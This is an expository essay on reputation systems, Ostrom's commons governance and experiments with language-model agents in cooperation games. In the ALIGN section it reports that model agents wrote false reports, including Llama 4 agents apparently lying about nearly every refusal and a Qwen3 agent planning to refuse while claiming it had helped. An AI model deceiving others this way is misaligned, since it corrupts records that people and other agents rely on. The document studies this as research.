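Sellers can also buy good ratings. If a seller with eight good reports and two bad ones pays for 18 more good ones, the beta estimate rises from 0.75 to 0.90, although the seller's service to real customers has not improved.

eBay accepts ratings only from people who have completed a transaction, which makes fakes more expensive but does not prevent them. Resnick and colleagues had to buy only a few of their own postcards to plant complaints. In 2006 Jennifer Brown and John Morgan described eBay listings for nearly worthless items that sold for pennies, where the real product was the positive rating that came with them.

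Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio (2022) followed Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups, typically refunding the purchase once a five-star review had appeared. Ratings and sales rose for a short time. After the sellers stopped paying, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews increased, which suggests that many of the products were poor. This pattern does not fit well with the explanation that good sellers were buying reviews just to get started.

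### Free names and false names

A trader with a bad record can abandon it and start again under a new identity, which is called whitewashing. This is easy on a site where anybody can register for free. Under the beta formula, anyone with more bad reports than good has an estimate below 0.5, which is a newcomer's estimate, and would do better by starting again.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*, showed that cooperation can survive when new names are free if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established traders. In the bicycle traders' prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 3 while its victim earns 0. If everyone treated newcomers well instead, a trader could cheat in every round, change names each time and keep earning 3 per round rather than 2.

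Now suppose established traders cheat each newcomer once, while the newcomer cooperates. The newcomer earns 0 in that round and counts as established afterwards. An established trader who cheats gains 1 but must start again under a new name and so loses 2 in the next round. If another round follows with probability δ, the expected loss is 2δ, so cheating brings no net gain when δ is at least 1/2. A newcomer who refuses to cooperate also gains 1 and loses 2 in the next round, so the same condition applies to newcomers.

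This protection disadvantages honest newcomers. In that first meeting, a newcomer and an established trader earn a total of 3 instead of 4, and the established trader gets all of it. Friedman and Resnick proved that when a large population occasionally makes mistakes, no other arrangement can support much more cooperation while names remain free. They discuss an entry fee, which would let established traders treat newcomers well but would exclude people who expect to earn little. They also suggest giving each person a single free name for a given market, with no replacements.

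eBay buyers impose dues of a kind when they pay new sellers less. At $1.23 a lot, an established seller who kept a $15 payment without sending the postcards, and had to start again, would lose more than he gained after 13 further sales. New sellers have much less to lose. The new identities in the postcard experiment collected up to 17 positive ratings without any detectable improvement in their prices, so throwing one of those records away would have cost very little. eBay has since promised refunds to buyers whose items do not arrive or do not match the description, so buyers no longer depend on ratings alone.

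In a Sybil attack, someone uses many false identities at once to distort a reputation system or a vote. Eighteen such identities could supply the 18 reports that raised a seller's estimate to 0.90. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a central authority to certify identities, these attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. For example, a network might ask each participant to solve a hard puzzle to prove that a separate computer is behind each name. An attacker with 100 times the computing power of an ordinary user could still pass as 100 people. Unless everyone solves the puzzles at the same moment, one computer can also solve them in turn for many names.

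EigenTrust offers some protection because new identities start with no trust, and their praise carries no weight until trusted users have received good files from them. This works only because the designers chose a few users to trust at the start, which brings back a small central authority.

Certification can in principle stop Sybil attacks completely, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each person gets only one identity. Somebody usually has to check by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive in a large system, and the certifying authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities. A company such as eBay can ask its sellers for a bank account or an identity document, but an open network with no owner has nobody to do the checking.

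## Monitoring and graduated fines in shared resources

Farmers who share an irrigation canal can watch each other directly, unlike traders on eBay. In parts of eastern Spain, farmers have used this to enforce their own rules for centuries.

Canal water, fisheries, forests and pastures are common-pool resources, meaning that many people draw on them and what one person takes is gone for the others. Each user gains by taking a little more, but if everyone does so the resource may run out. The ecologist Garrett Hardin called this the tragedy of the commons in 1968, and many scholars concluded that only government control or private ownership could prevent it. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) described communities that had managed shared resources without either.

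### Water turns in Valencia

The plain around Valencia gets little rain, and its farmers depend on canals fed by the Turia River. Eighty-four farmers from two of these canals met in a monastery in 1435 to write down who had a right to water, how they would share maintenance and what fines rule-breakers would pay. Some of the rules probably date from before 1238, when Christian forces took the city from its Muslim rulers.

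When water is short, as it usually is, it passes along each canal from farm to farm in a fixed order. When a farmer's turn comes, he opens his gate and takes as much as his crops need, as long as he wastes none. No farmer knows exactly when his turn will come, and one who isn't ready has to wait for the next round. As his turn approaches, he works close to the canal, where he can see whether the neighbour ahead of him is still taking water. The neighbour can also see whether he opens his own gate too early. Monitoring takes almost no extra effort because both would be there anyway.

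Paid guards called ditch-riders also patrol the canals. They answer to the syndic, whom the farmers of each canal elect every two or three years. He must farm land on that canal himself. He can fine offenders, and he can lose his job if he shares out the water unfairly.

Anyone can complain about the conduct of a farmer, a guard or a syndic to the Water Tribunal, which meets on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral. The judges are the syndics of seven canals, but the syndic whose canal is involved does not take part in the decision. There are no lawyers. The presiding judge questions the people involved in front of a crowd, and the court decides immediately.

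The best early records of fines come from Castellón, a similar irrigated plain nearby, where the books for 1443 and 1486 survive. They list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards started about two thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. About 42% of the fines were for trying to get water illegally, and the others were for harming people in other ways, such as flooding a road.

The rules allowed high fines, but offenders were actually fined a few pennies at most. The amount depended on how serious the offence was, on the state of the economy and probably on what the offender could afford. The accuser received a third of the money and the syndic the rest. Reporting a thief could therefore bring a small profit, whereas players in most public goods experiments have to pay to punish.

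Theft seems to have been rare. Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 irrigators each had about 25 chances to steal water in a year, or 25,000 in total, while the books record about 200 thefts, a rate of 0.8%. Even if the guards missed three of every four thefts, the true rate was about 3%. The estimate is rough because it depends on a guess about how long each round of turns took.

### Why a few pennies can be enough

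A small fine doesn't deter much by itself. If a thief gains *g* from the water, gets caught with probability *p* and then pays a fine *F*, stealing is profitable whenever *g* is greater than *pF*. But in these communities the guard also stopped the theft, so a thief who was caught might get little or no water, and the neighbours soon heard about it.

Ostrom's main explanation is that most users were willing to follow the rules as long as most others did. A farmer doesn't want to obey while everyone else steals, so he wants evidence that the others are obeying too. Monitoring gives him that evidence even when it catches nobody. If guards catch him stealing, he learns that they would probably catch others as well, which gives him a reason to obey again. But a farmer who normally obeys and steals once to save his crop may resent a heavy fine and become less willing to cooperate.

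Monitoring with graduated fines is much more forgiving than never cooperating again after one defection. Ostrom describes a Japanese village, Yamanaka, where almost everybody broke the rules of the shared land during the depression of the 1930s and knew that the others were doing the same. Inspectors said nothing because they sympathised and expected the hardship to pass. The villagers tried to limit what they took, and the commons survived. In another village, Shiwa, such tolerance was too risky during a severe drought, when a single breach in a dike could do great damage. The guards were also tempted to break the rules, so all the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night.

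Small first fines also work better if later ones are larger. *Water Theft As Social Insurance* (Donna and Espín-Sánchez, 2019) studies 282 trials between 1851 and 1948 in Mula, a town further south in the Murcia region. Farmers found guilty had to pay for the stolen water and usually also paid a fine of up to 25 pesetas, about a labourer's weekly wage. The average fine was 5 pesetas, but repeat offenders paid 20 to 25. A shorter account (Donna and Espin-Sanchez, 2021) translates a 1906 judgment against five men who took water from the main canal for their potatoes. The court fined them two pesetas each because it was their first offence, and warned that the next fine would be larger.

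Suppose guards catch every thief, and the fine is 5 pesetas for a first offence and 25 after that. After paying for the water, but before any fine, a farmer would gain 20 pesetas by stealing when his trees are about to die and 8 in an ordinary week. He would steal in both situations if the fine were always 5, but if it were always 25, he would let his trees die rather than steal.

With rising fines, a farmer with a clean record gains 15 pesetas by stealing in an emergency. A farmer with a conviction would lose 5, so he would have to let his trees die. If there is a 60% chance of another emergency later, a clean record is worth 0.6 × 15 = 9 pesetas. A first theft therefore costs him 14 pesetas, the fine of 5 plus the 9 his clean record was worth. That is enough to stop him in an ordinary week but not in an emergency.

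Donna and Espín-Sánchez argue that this kind of leniency benefited the whole community. Mula sold its water at auction for cash, and poor farmers who had run out of money could not borrow. The judges could not be sure whether a thief was desperate or greedy, but a farmer who stole repeatedly was more likely to be greedy.

The evidence for this is rather thin. Only seven of the cases involved repeat offenders, although rising fines could be why there were so few. Mula was also unusual in separating ownership of water from ownership of land, and only owners of water rights could become judges. In Castellón, where some people offended several times in a year, the historian Thomas Glick found none who received a large fine.

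Ostrom expects users to escalate sanctions against people who keep breaking the rules, up to banishment. She says this when explaining her formal principle, but the principle itself refers only to the seriousness and context of an offence. Donna and Espín-Sánchez's claim that she does not mention harsher punishment for repeat offenders is therefore true only of the principle.

### Eight principles and their record

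Ostrom compared irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines with shared mountain land in Switzerland and Japan. The communities had very different rules, so she looked for more general features they had in common and arrived at eight design principles. She called the list speculative and did not claim that a community needed all eight to succeed.

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 later studies and found 77 cases with enough detail to code. It split three of the principles into two parts each. The table shows how many communities managed their resource successfully over the long term with and without each condition.

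| Condition | Successes when present | Successes when absent |
|---|---|---|
| **1a. It is clear who may use the resource** | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| **1b. The resource has clear boundaries** | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| **2a. The rules suit local conditions** | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| **2b. Users' benefits are in proportion to what they put in** | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| **3. Most users can take part in changing the rules** | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
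| **4a. Monitors check the users and the resource** | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| **4b. The monitors are users or answer to them** | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| **5. Sanctions are graduated** | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| **6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply** | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| **7. The government lets users make their own rules** | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| **8. Larger systems have several layers of organisation** | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

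The strongest result is that monitoring works better when the monitors answer to the people who use the resource. Cox and colleagues describe two forests in Nepal. In one, the local users paid and supervised the guards. In the other, the local authorities paid them and the users had no say, and people were starting to cut too much wood. Guards who gain nothing from a healthy forest have less reason to stop their friends from taking timber.

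Graduated sanctions did less well. Of the communities that had them, 65% succeeded, compared with 25% of those that did not. Some critics argue that communities with strong social ties don't need sanctions at all. A study of water management in western Zimbabwe found that people preferred to spend time negotiating a consensus. Users' role in making rules can also be weak in practice, because powerful local people or officials can take over a village assembly that exists on paper.

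These comparisons can't show that the principles caused success. A healthy community may find it easier to hold meetings and supervise guards, and researchers who know a case went well may look harder for the features Ostrom described. A study of 95 community forests in India found that forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards when their forest was already in poor condition. The reviewers all worked at Indiana University, where Ostrom's research group was based, though they followed the original researchers' judgements when these differed from their own.

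Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld (2010) took more direct measurements among 49 groups that managed forests in Ethiopia. They used a game played for money to identify conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do, and asked members how much time they spent patrolling the forest. Groups with more conditional cooperators had forests in better condition. Conditional cooperators also spent more time on patrol, which seems to be one of the main ways they got others to cooperate. This supports Ostrom's claim that people who want to cooperate will take on the work of monitoring each other. However, the researchers did not assign patrols at random, so the size of their effect is uncertain.

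Formal rules and cooperative values also seem to depend on each other. *The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management*, a later study by Rustagi, found the best forests where groups had both, and no comparable success where they had only one.

Good rules can also make monitoring easier. According to Janssen, Lee and Tyson, in *The effect of constrained communication and limited information*, some Alpine communities cut their shared timber on an agreed date, divide it into roughly equal stacks and distribute these by lot. Anyone who cuts a tree at another time is obviously breaking the rules, so nobody needs to count the trees each household takes.

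### How typical are these communities?

Ostrom chose communities whose institutions had already lasted for generations. She admitted that these cases showed self-government was feasible, but not that it was likely. She studied failures later in the book, and the review by Cox and colleagues includes many, which reduces the bias toward successes. But communities whose commons collapsed long ago left fewer records and attracted fewer researchers, so the true failure rate is unknown.

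Historians have also questioned the Spanish cases. Samuel Garrido concluded that Spanish irrigation communities did not follow all eight principles. In *Las huertas valencianas*, Peris-Albentosa (2015) called for updating Ostrom's account of the Valencian canals to reflect research since the 1980s.

A more serious limitation is that the farmers could hardly leave. In Valencia the right to water belongs to the land, so a farmer who cheated his neighbours would still be living beside them the next year, and probably for the rest of his life. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this means a δ close to 1. Ostrom's first principle is about boundaries because, as she argued, when anyone may join in and take from a resource, its users come to care less about the future and their situation approaches a one-shot game.

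Large groups can govern a shared resource by dividing into smaller ones. The irrigated land around Valencia covers 16,000 hectares, too much for all the farmers to know each other. Each canal governs itself, and the syndics meet to deal with problems that affect several canals. This works because a farmer deals mostly with the same few neighbours. Dividing the farmers by canal would not help much if those neighbours changed every day.

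### Language models share a fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) tested whether language-model agents could look after a shared resource. In its simulation, GovSim, five agents, all running on the same model, fish in a lake for up to 12 months. Each month, the agents privately choose how much to catch. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit of 100 units, but the fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5. The agents learn what everyone caught and can discuss what to do next. In two other versions, the agents share a pasture or run factories that pollute a river.

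If the lake holds *h* units and the agents catch *H* in total, the stock next month is 2(*h* − *H*). The stock avoids shrinking only if *H* is at most *h*/2, so each agent can take a tenth of it. If the lake starts full, each agent can catch 10 units a month, or 120 over the year. If each agent takes 20 in the first month, the lake is empty and each ends the year with 20.

Suppose instead that one agent takes 20 every month while the others continue to take 10. The stock falls from 100 to 80 and then to 40, which is too few fish for the third month's catch. The greedy agent gets at most 60 units, half of what it would have caught by restraining itself. Overfishing benefits the agent only if the others cut their own catch to make up for it. A selfish agent that could plan ahead would therefore often have reason to hold back.

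Among the models of 2024, only the largest and most powerful ever kept the shared resource going for the full year, and the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of these failures to poor reasoning about the long-term effects of each catch. Telling the agents how much they could all take before the resource would shrink made it last longer. Piatti and colleagues call this universalization, because it asks an agent to consider what would happen if everybody did the same. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) confirmed that large models could sustain the resource with or without this hint, whereas smaller models needed it. This is what we would expect if the small models failed more because of poor arithmetic and foresight than because of a lack of goodwill.

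Piatti and colleagues found that agents overused the resource more when they could not discuss it with each other, and call communication "key to success". Talking helps people too, as in the public goods games with fines that Alsobay and colleagues ran. Janssen and colleagues report that discussion helps people less when they have limited information about the resource, possibly because conditional cooperators need to see that others are keeping to an agreement.

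In GovSim, that information is complete, and the agents get it without having to patrol the lake. Nobody can hide fish. The agents also cannot fine or exclude anyone, though later researchers have given AI agents such powers in other games. GovSim therefore tests whether agents can reach an agreement and stick to it, but leaves out most of the problems that Valencia's guards and court exist to solve.

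The agreements were still fragile. When Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer that tried only to maximise its own catch, the agents' earnings became less equal and cooperation sometimes collapsed. Devang Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, which simulated resource sharing over 12 rounds. Groups of cooperative agents always lasted to the end and never overused the resource, but uncooperative behaviour could make a group collapse within one to seven rounds. Newer models may have largely solved the planning problem in this simple setting, which would leave uncooperative agents as the remaining danger. Ostrom's communities had guards because they expected some people not to cooperate.

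Researchers have since adapted GovSim to isolate other conditions. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), agents can see all earlier catches but can't talk, which separates monitoring from discussion. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* gives one agent the right to take everything left, whereas the original agents had equal rights. Real canals often fall between these two arrangements, since farmers upstream can reach the water first.

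Some of this recent work uses fairly old models. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, ran GovSim with GPT-4.1, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, which were well behind the strongest models available when the paper appeared in August. Failures in such studies may be weak evidence about the agents companies were deploying by then.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) is the closest counterpart to the meeting in the monastery. It tests whether agents that govern a shared resource in GovSim through executable rules can adapt those rules during a collapse. Letting agents change their own rules puts Ostrom's third principle into practice. Valencia's farmers had agreed beforehand what to do in an extreme drought. They first voluntarily shortened their turns, and if the drought continued, the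 syndic decided how long each farmer could have water, based on the state of his crops and the needs of the others.

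## Language-model agents that see or spread reputations

The agents in GovSim always dealt with the same four others. Agents in a large market will often meet strangers and have to rely on records or what other agents tell them. Researchers have tested this mainly with the donation game, in which a donor gives up something so that a recipient gains more than the donor loses.

### Strategies passed down between generations

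Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play 12 rounds of such a game. Each agent started with 10 units. A donor could give up any share of its units, and the recipient received twice that amount. Agents switched between donor and recipient every round, and no two met more than once, so a recipient could never repay its donor.

Donors saw a short history of the recipient. A donor paired with Ana might read that Ana gave 60% of her units to Bob in the last round, that Bob gave 50% to Carla in the round before, and that Carla gave 50% to Dan before that. After the last round, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own. The process ran for ten generations, to imitate users replacing agents that do badly.

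If every donor gave everything, the average agent would finish with 30,720 units. Vallinder and Hughes ran the game five times with each of three models from 2024. The average wealth of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents rose over the generations, although two of the five runs failed. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents did not improve reliably, and GPT-4o agents ended up poorer in all five runs. In Claude's two failed runs, the first generation gave away an average of 44% and 47%, compared with 50 to 54% in the three successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group needs a minimum of early generosity for cooperation to grow, though five runs are too few to show what that minimum is.

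In a second version, donors could also spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude agents became somewhat richer on average, Gemini agents became much poorer, and GPT-4o agents changed little. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65%, and Claude agents in 0.06%, a handful of times across all five runs. The threat of punishment alone may have helped the Claude agents, as it did the students in Zurich who contributed more before anyone had fined them. But Claude's runs varied so much that chance could also explain the gain.

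It is unclear how much of Claude's improvement came from selecting good strategies. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had just read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous, so donations could have risen or fallen even if the surviving half had been chosen at random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) adds a neutral condition, without selection, to separate such changes from the effect of selection.

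### Agents that write the record themselves

Vallinder and Hughes gave donors an accurate record, but in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) the agents write the record themselves. In this system, called ALIGN, the recipient sees what the donor did, picks one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a public message of up to 150 words. One agent thanked its donor by writing "your 1-unit cost yielded me 5 units". The messages stay in a log that every agent can read, and a donor considers this log and its own experience before deciding whether to help.

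The main game had nine agents, a cost *c* of 1 and a benefit *b* of 5. It lasted 36 rounds, one for each pair of agents, and each agent was a donor four times and a recipient four times. The prompt told agents to be self-interested, rational and far-sighted. It also told them either that the game would end after 36 rounds or that it would never end, though both versions stopped after 36.

Suppose that a payoff in the next round is worth δ times as much to an agent as the same payoff now, and that nobody helps an agent reported for refusing. An agent that always helps alternates between paying *c* and receiving *b*, which is worth

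−*c* + δ*b* − δ²*c* + δ³*b* − … = (δ*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ²).

An agent that refuses to help gets nothing from then on. It therefore does better by helping when δ exceeds *c*/*b*, which is 1/5 in this game. This condition has the same form as Nowak and Sigmund's *q* > *c*/*b*, with the agent's patience, δ, replacing *q*, the probability that donors know its record.

Self-interested agents should never help if there is no gossip or if they know which round is the last. If there is gossip and no known last round, they may all help, but they may also all refuse, because an agent gains nothing by helping if nobody else acts on the log. The table shows how often donors helped when δ was 0.99.

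| | Endless game, no gossip | Endless game, gossip | Known end, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off** | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| **Kimi-K2** | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on** | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| **o4-mini** | 0% | 98% | 2% |

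Zhu and colleagues class the first four as chat models and the last four as reasoning models. With gossip in the endless game, the two groups helped about equally often, 87% and 85% of the time on average. They differed more when helping did not benefit the helper. GPT-4o mini kept helping when the game had a known end, whereas the reasoning models almost never did. This may explain why models with stronger reasoning have cooperated less in other studies, if those studies gave them no selfish reason to cooperate.

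The agents' patience mattered too. When δ is 0.1, a policy of helping is worth about −0.5 under the formula, and DeepSeek's reasoning model never helped. When δ is 0.5, the policy is worth 2, and the model helped 80% of the time. In one of its notes, the model put the value of cooperating at "approximately 2". GPT-4o mini helped every time at both settings, so it was probably not weighing the future at all.

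Results in the other three games depended heavily on the model. One was a market in which six sellers could save money by supplying poor goods and six buyers could post reviews. Reviews raised the rate at which DeepSeek's reasoning model supplied good quality from 11% to 99%, and the rate at which it bought the more expensive customised product from 8% to 95%. GPT-4o mini supplied good quality only 13% of the time even with reviews, and its traders earned no more than without them. In an investment game, gossip raised the share that DeepSeek's reasoning model entrusted to strangers from 0% to 70%, but Kimi-K2 invested nothing with or without gossip. In a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners, gossip brought cooperation to 100% for DeepSeek's reasoning model but only 17% for Llama 4.

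### Lies and persistent defectors

Some agents wrote false reports without being asked to. An agent running on Gemini praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused, and one running on Qwen3 condemned a donor that had helped. The high rates of helping in the table include games with such reports, so the other agents could tolerate a few.

The agents had little reason to lie, however. In the theoretical argument, a witness earns the same whatever it writes. Competing sellers, by contrast, could each gain by slandering the other.

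Lying became more common when Zhu and colleagues also let donors report on themselves. DeepSeek's reasoning model still always helped and told the truth, and o4-mini nearly always did both. Helping fell from 94% to 15% for Llama 4, from 73% to 22% for Kimi-K2 and from 69% to zero for Qwen3. Only 15% of Llama 4's reports were true, so it apparently lied about nearly every refusal. One Qwen3 agent reasoned that since nobody had a record in the first round, it could refuse, claim to have helped and leave the others unsure whom to believe. Zhu and colleagues call the system robust in this test, which is fair for five of the models but not for the three that largely stopped cooperating.

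Zhu and colleagues also introduced an agent that always refused to help and never posted anything. The others helped it less and less as reports about it accumulated. In another test, two attackers refused everyone, praised each other and accused honest agents of defecting. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the attackers, because they compared the messages with their own experience. However, the attackers could not return under new names, as they could have on an open network.

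The record may not need to be in words. When agents could post only a 1 or a 0 and had no agreed meaning for either, o4-mini's rate of helping fell from 98% to 20%. Once the prompt explained that 1 meant approval and 0 a warning, o4-mini, GPT-4o mini and both versions of DeepSeek helped at least 99% of the time. The other four models helped less than they had with written messages, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that digits cannot fully replace language. Their evidence for this is weak because they ran each condition only five times. Gemini's rate was 60% with messages and 47% with digits, but both figures have standard errors of 20 points or more.

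### Do agents excuse a justified refusal?

Under the stable rules from the theory of indirect reciprocity, Carla can refuse to help Dan, a known defector, without damaging her good reputation. Vallinder and Hughes chose their three-step trace to make this possible, because a donor who sees that Carla gave little to Dan can also see how Dan treated someone else.

The one late Claude strategy that they print in full uses this information the wrong way round. It takes 76% of the share that the recipient last gave, 19% of the share that the recipient's partner gave and 5% of the share given one step further back, then adds 19 percentage points, up to a limit of 89%. Suppose Carla gave Dan 30% and the last figure in the trace is 50%. If Dan had been generous and given 70%, the formula awards Carla 58%. If he had given only 10%, she gets 46%. Carla therefore does worse after being stingy with a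 miser than after being stingy with a generous partner. (There is a separate penalty for recipients who gave less than 24%, but it does not consider their partners at all.)

This is only one strategy, from a randomly selected agent, but it suggests that Claude mainly learned from the trace how generous the population was, a possibility that Vallinder and Hughes also raise. The extra 19 points may have increased cooperation more than any judgement of character did. If everyone has been giving the same share, the next donor to follow the formula gives 19 points more, until donations reach the limit.

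ALIGN has a similar weakness in its theory. To prove that gossip can support cooperation, Zhu and colleagues use a strategy in which donors refuse anyone who has been reported for refusing, and recipients report every refusal truthfully. They do not consider that this strategy has the same flaw as image scoring. If Dan has been reported for refusing somebody, Carla must refuse him. He then truthfully reports her and nobody helps her again, so she would do better to help him. Sugden's rule would repair the argument, since donors who read the log can also see that Dan had already refused somebody.

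Real agents reading real messages might work this out, but the tests with defectors could not show whether they did. The persistent defector never posted anything, so agents that refused it got no bad report from it. The two attackers slandered honest agents anyway, so refusing them did no extra damage.

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of a donor helping or refusing to help a recipient. Each description included the recipient's reputation, and the models had to judge whether the donor was now good or bad. When the recipient had a good reputation, nearly all the models judged donors who helped as good and those who refused as bad.

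Most models approved of helping recipients with bad reputations, but they disagreed about refusing to help them. Claude 3.5 Haiku was close to image scoring, which condemns every refusal. Newer and larger models in most families moved towards simple standing, which excuses refusing to help a bad recipient. Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, which excuses the same refusals but condemns people who help bad recipients. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no consistent rule. Models from the same company could differ as much as models from rival companies, as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

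Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 players who accepted a model's verdicts and copied whichever strategies earned most. When all players shared the same opinions, they cooperated 96% of the time under stern judging, 75% under simple standing and 51% under image scoring. When each player kept private opinions, Llama 3.3's rule produced almost no cooperation, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's still produced a moderate amount. This matches the theory, in which disagreements spread under stern judging. When told to maximise cooperation, all the models tested moved towards image scoring, which would help when opinions are private but would be a poor choice for a shared public record.

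Copies of one model probably avoid such disagreements if they read the same text. But nearly all the models changed some verdicts depending on the names in the description, and they were even more sensitive to the situation it described. Two copies could therefore disagree about Carla after hearing different accounts of what she did. ALIGN's public log largely prevents this. In RepuNet, the system in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), an agent decides after each encounter whether to gossip and with whom, so agents can easily hear different stories.

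### From games to real use

In 2023, the economist John Horton used language models as stand-ins for people in economic experiments. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) examines a question his work raised, which is what a model's behaviour in such a game is evidence of. The model may recognise the game. The donation game and the prisoner's dilemma appear in many papers and textbooks, and Vallinder and Hughes warn that one model's training data may include more of a particular game than another's. Zhu and colleagues accept that cooperation in ALIGN may partly depend on ideas about praise, punishment and reputation that models learned from human writing.

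Even then, the cooperation would be real, since agents in actual use are trained on the same texts. But an agent that knows what to do in a donation game may not recognize the same dilemma in a dispute over late deliveries. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* partly addresses this problem by not telling its agents the rules of their market, so they cannot plan a strategy around them. *The Reciprocity Gradient* uses no language and tests whether agents can discover cooperation through reputation by learning from rewards. Researchers could place such an agent among language models as a comparison that has not been trained on text.

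The prompts also encourage the agents to help. In ALIGN, each donor reads that the recipient's message will remain visible to everyone, and the rules of the game add that future agents "may condition their behavior on past messages". As Zhu and colleagues say, the agents' stated objective does not mention cooperation or reputation, but this hint comes close to explaining why a selfish agent should help. The standard prompt also explained how to check for an equilibrium. Without that explanation, Gemini's rate of helping rose from 60% to 91%, while Llama 4's fell from 94% to 58%. Without a step that let agents reflect on past rounds, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 stopped helping altogether. DeepSeek's reasoning model helped every time in both tests and o4-mini nearly every time, so their results do not seem to depend on these details.

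*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) sets out a more systematic check. It varies how a prompt describes the agent's character, the game and the earlier moves in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, and compares the effects when a model plays against a fixed program and against another model. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) points out that games with people are also sensitive to their design. But an experimenter can ask people what they thought the game was about, and has more reason to believe their answers than a model's.

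Some surprising results may be recording errors. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects the first release of its own benchmark, in which software had recorded default values as models' choices and an unflagged zero had created a false effect of wording. Reasoning models are especially likely to be misrecorded because they can reach their output limit before answering. A program that counted a blank answer as a refusal would make such a model look completely selfish. This is unlikely to explain the zeros in ALIGN, since the same models helped often once they could gossip.

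Groups of AI agents can also cooperate about as often as groups of people do, but for the wrong reasons. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared language models with people in repeated social dilemmas on networks, and found that the similarity between groups did not extend to individuals. AI agents don't need to behave like people, but Claude's formula raises the same difficulty. Agents using it would appear to enforce a norm as long as everybody was generous, and their mistake would show only when somebody had good reason to refuse.

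These experiments leave out mixed populations, which are a harder test. Vallinder and Hughes gave all the agents in a run the same model, and Zhu and colleagues leave agents of differing abilities to future work. In a real market, an agent that judges like Claude 3.5 Haiku would mark Carla down for refusing Dan, while one that follows simple standing would not. The two would disagree about everyone who had refused a cheat, even if neither had misread anything.

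Real dealings also lack the clear evidence that ALIGN provides. In ALIGN, the recipient knows at once whether the donor helped, whereas a buyer may need weeks to discover that a product is faulty. Each agent in ALIGN reads the entire public log, which would be impossible in a large market. Zhu and colleagues suggest retrieving only the messages about the current partner. That would work for image scoring, but a donor who looked up Carla would find Dan's complaint about her and nothing about Dan. The donor would have to look up Dan too before excusing her.

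## CoopEval: four cooperation mechanisms compared

The reputation experiments mostly tested one set of rules at a time, so they don't show whether gossip works better than, say, a contract. In CoopEval, a benchmark presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Tewolde and colleagues tested the same models under four sets of rules, which they call mechanisms: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. A mechanism in this sense leaves agents free to defect and adds no points to the game. It should also work on self-interested agents, so the prompts told every model to maximise its own points.

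The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, the older GPT-4o, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They played each other in every combination, three times each, and made more than 50,000 decisions. The prompts did not name the games and labelled the actions A0, A1 and so on, but the games were still easy to recognise. In one answer quoted in the paper, Gemini writes "This is a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" before working out that it should defect.

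### The four games

Two of the games are familiar. The prisoner's dilemma has the payoffs from the bicycle sale, and the public goods game has three players, who can each contribute one unit to a pot that grows by half before they divide it.

The trust game has an investor and a partner. The investor has already put $1 into the partner's business and can add another $4. The business multiplies the money by four. The partner must choose between splitting the proceeds equally and keeping them all, without knowing whether the investor added the $4.

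| | Partner shares | Partner keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Investor adds $4** | 10 each | investor 0, partner 20 |
| **Investor holds back** | investor 6, partner 2 | 4 each |

Only the partner has a reason to cheat. An investor who expected an equal split would add the money, because 10 is more than 6. But the partner always earns more by keeping everything, so an investor who works this out withholds the money, and each ends up with 4. An eBay buyer who pays before the parcel arrives is in a similar position to the investor.

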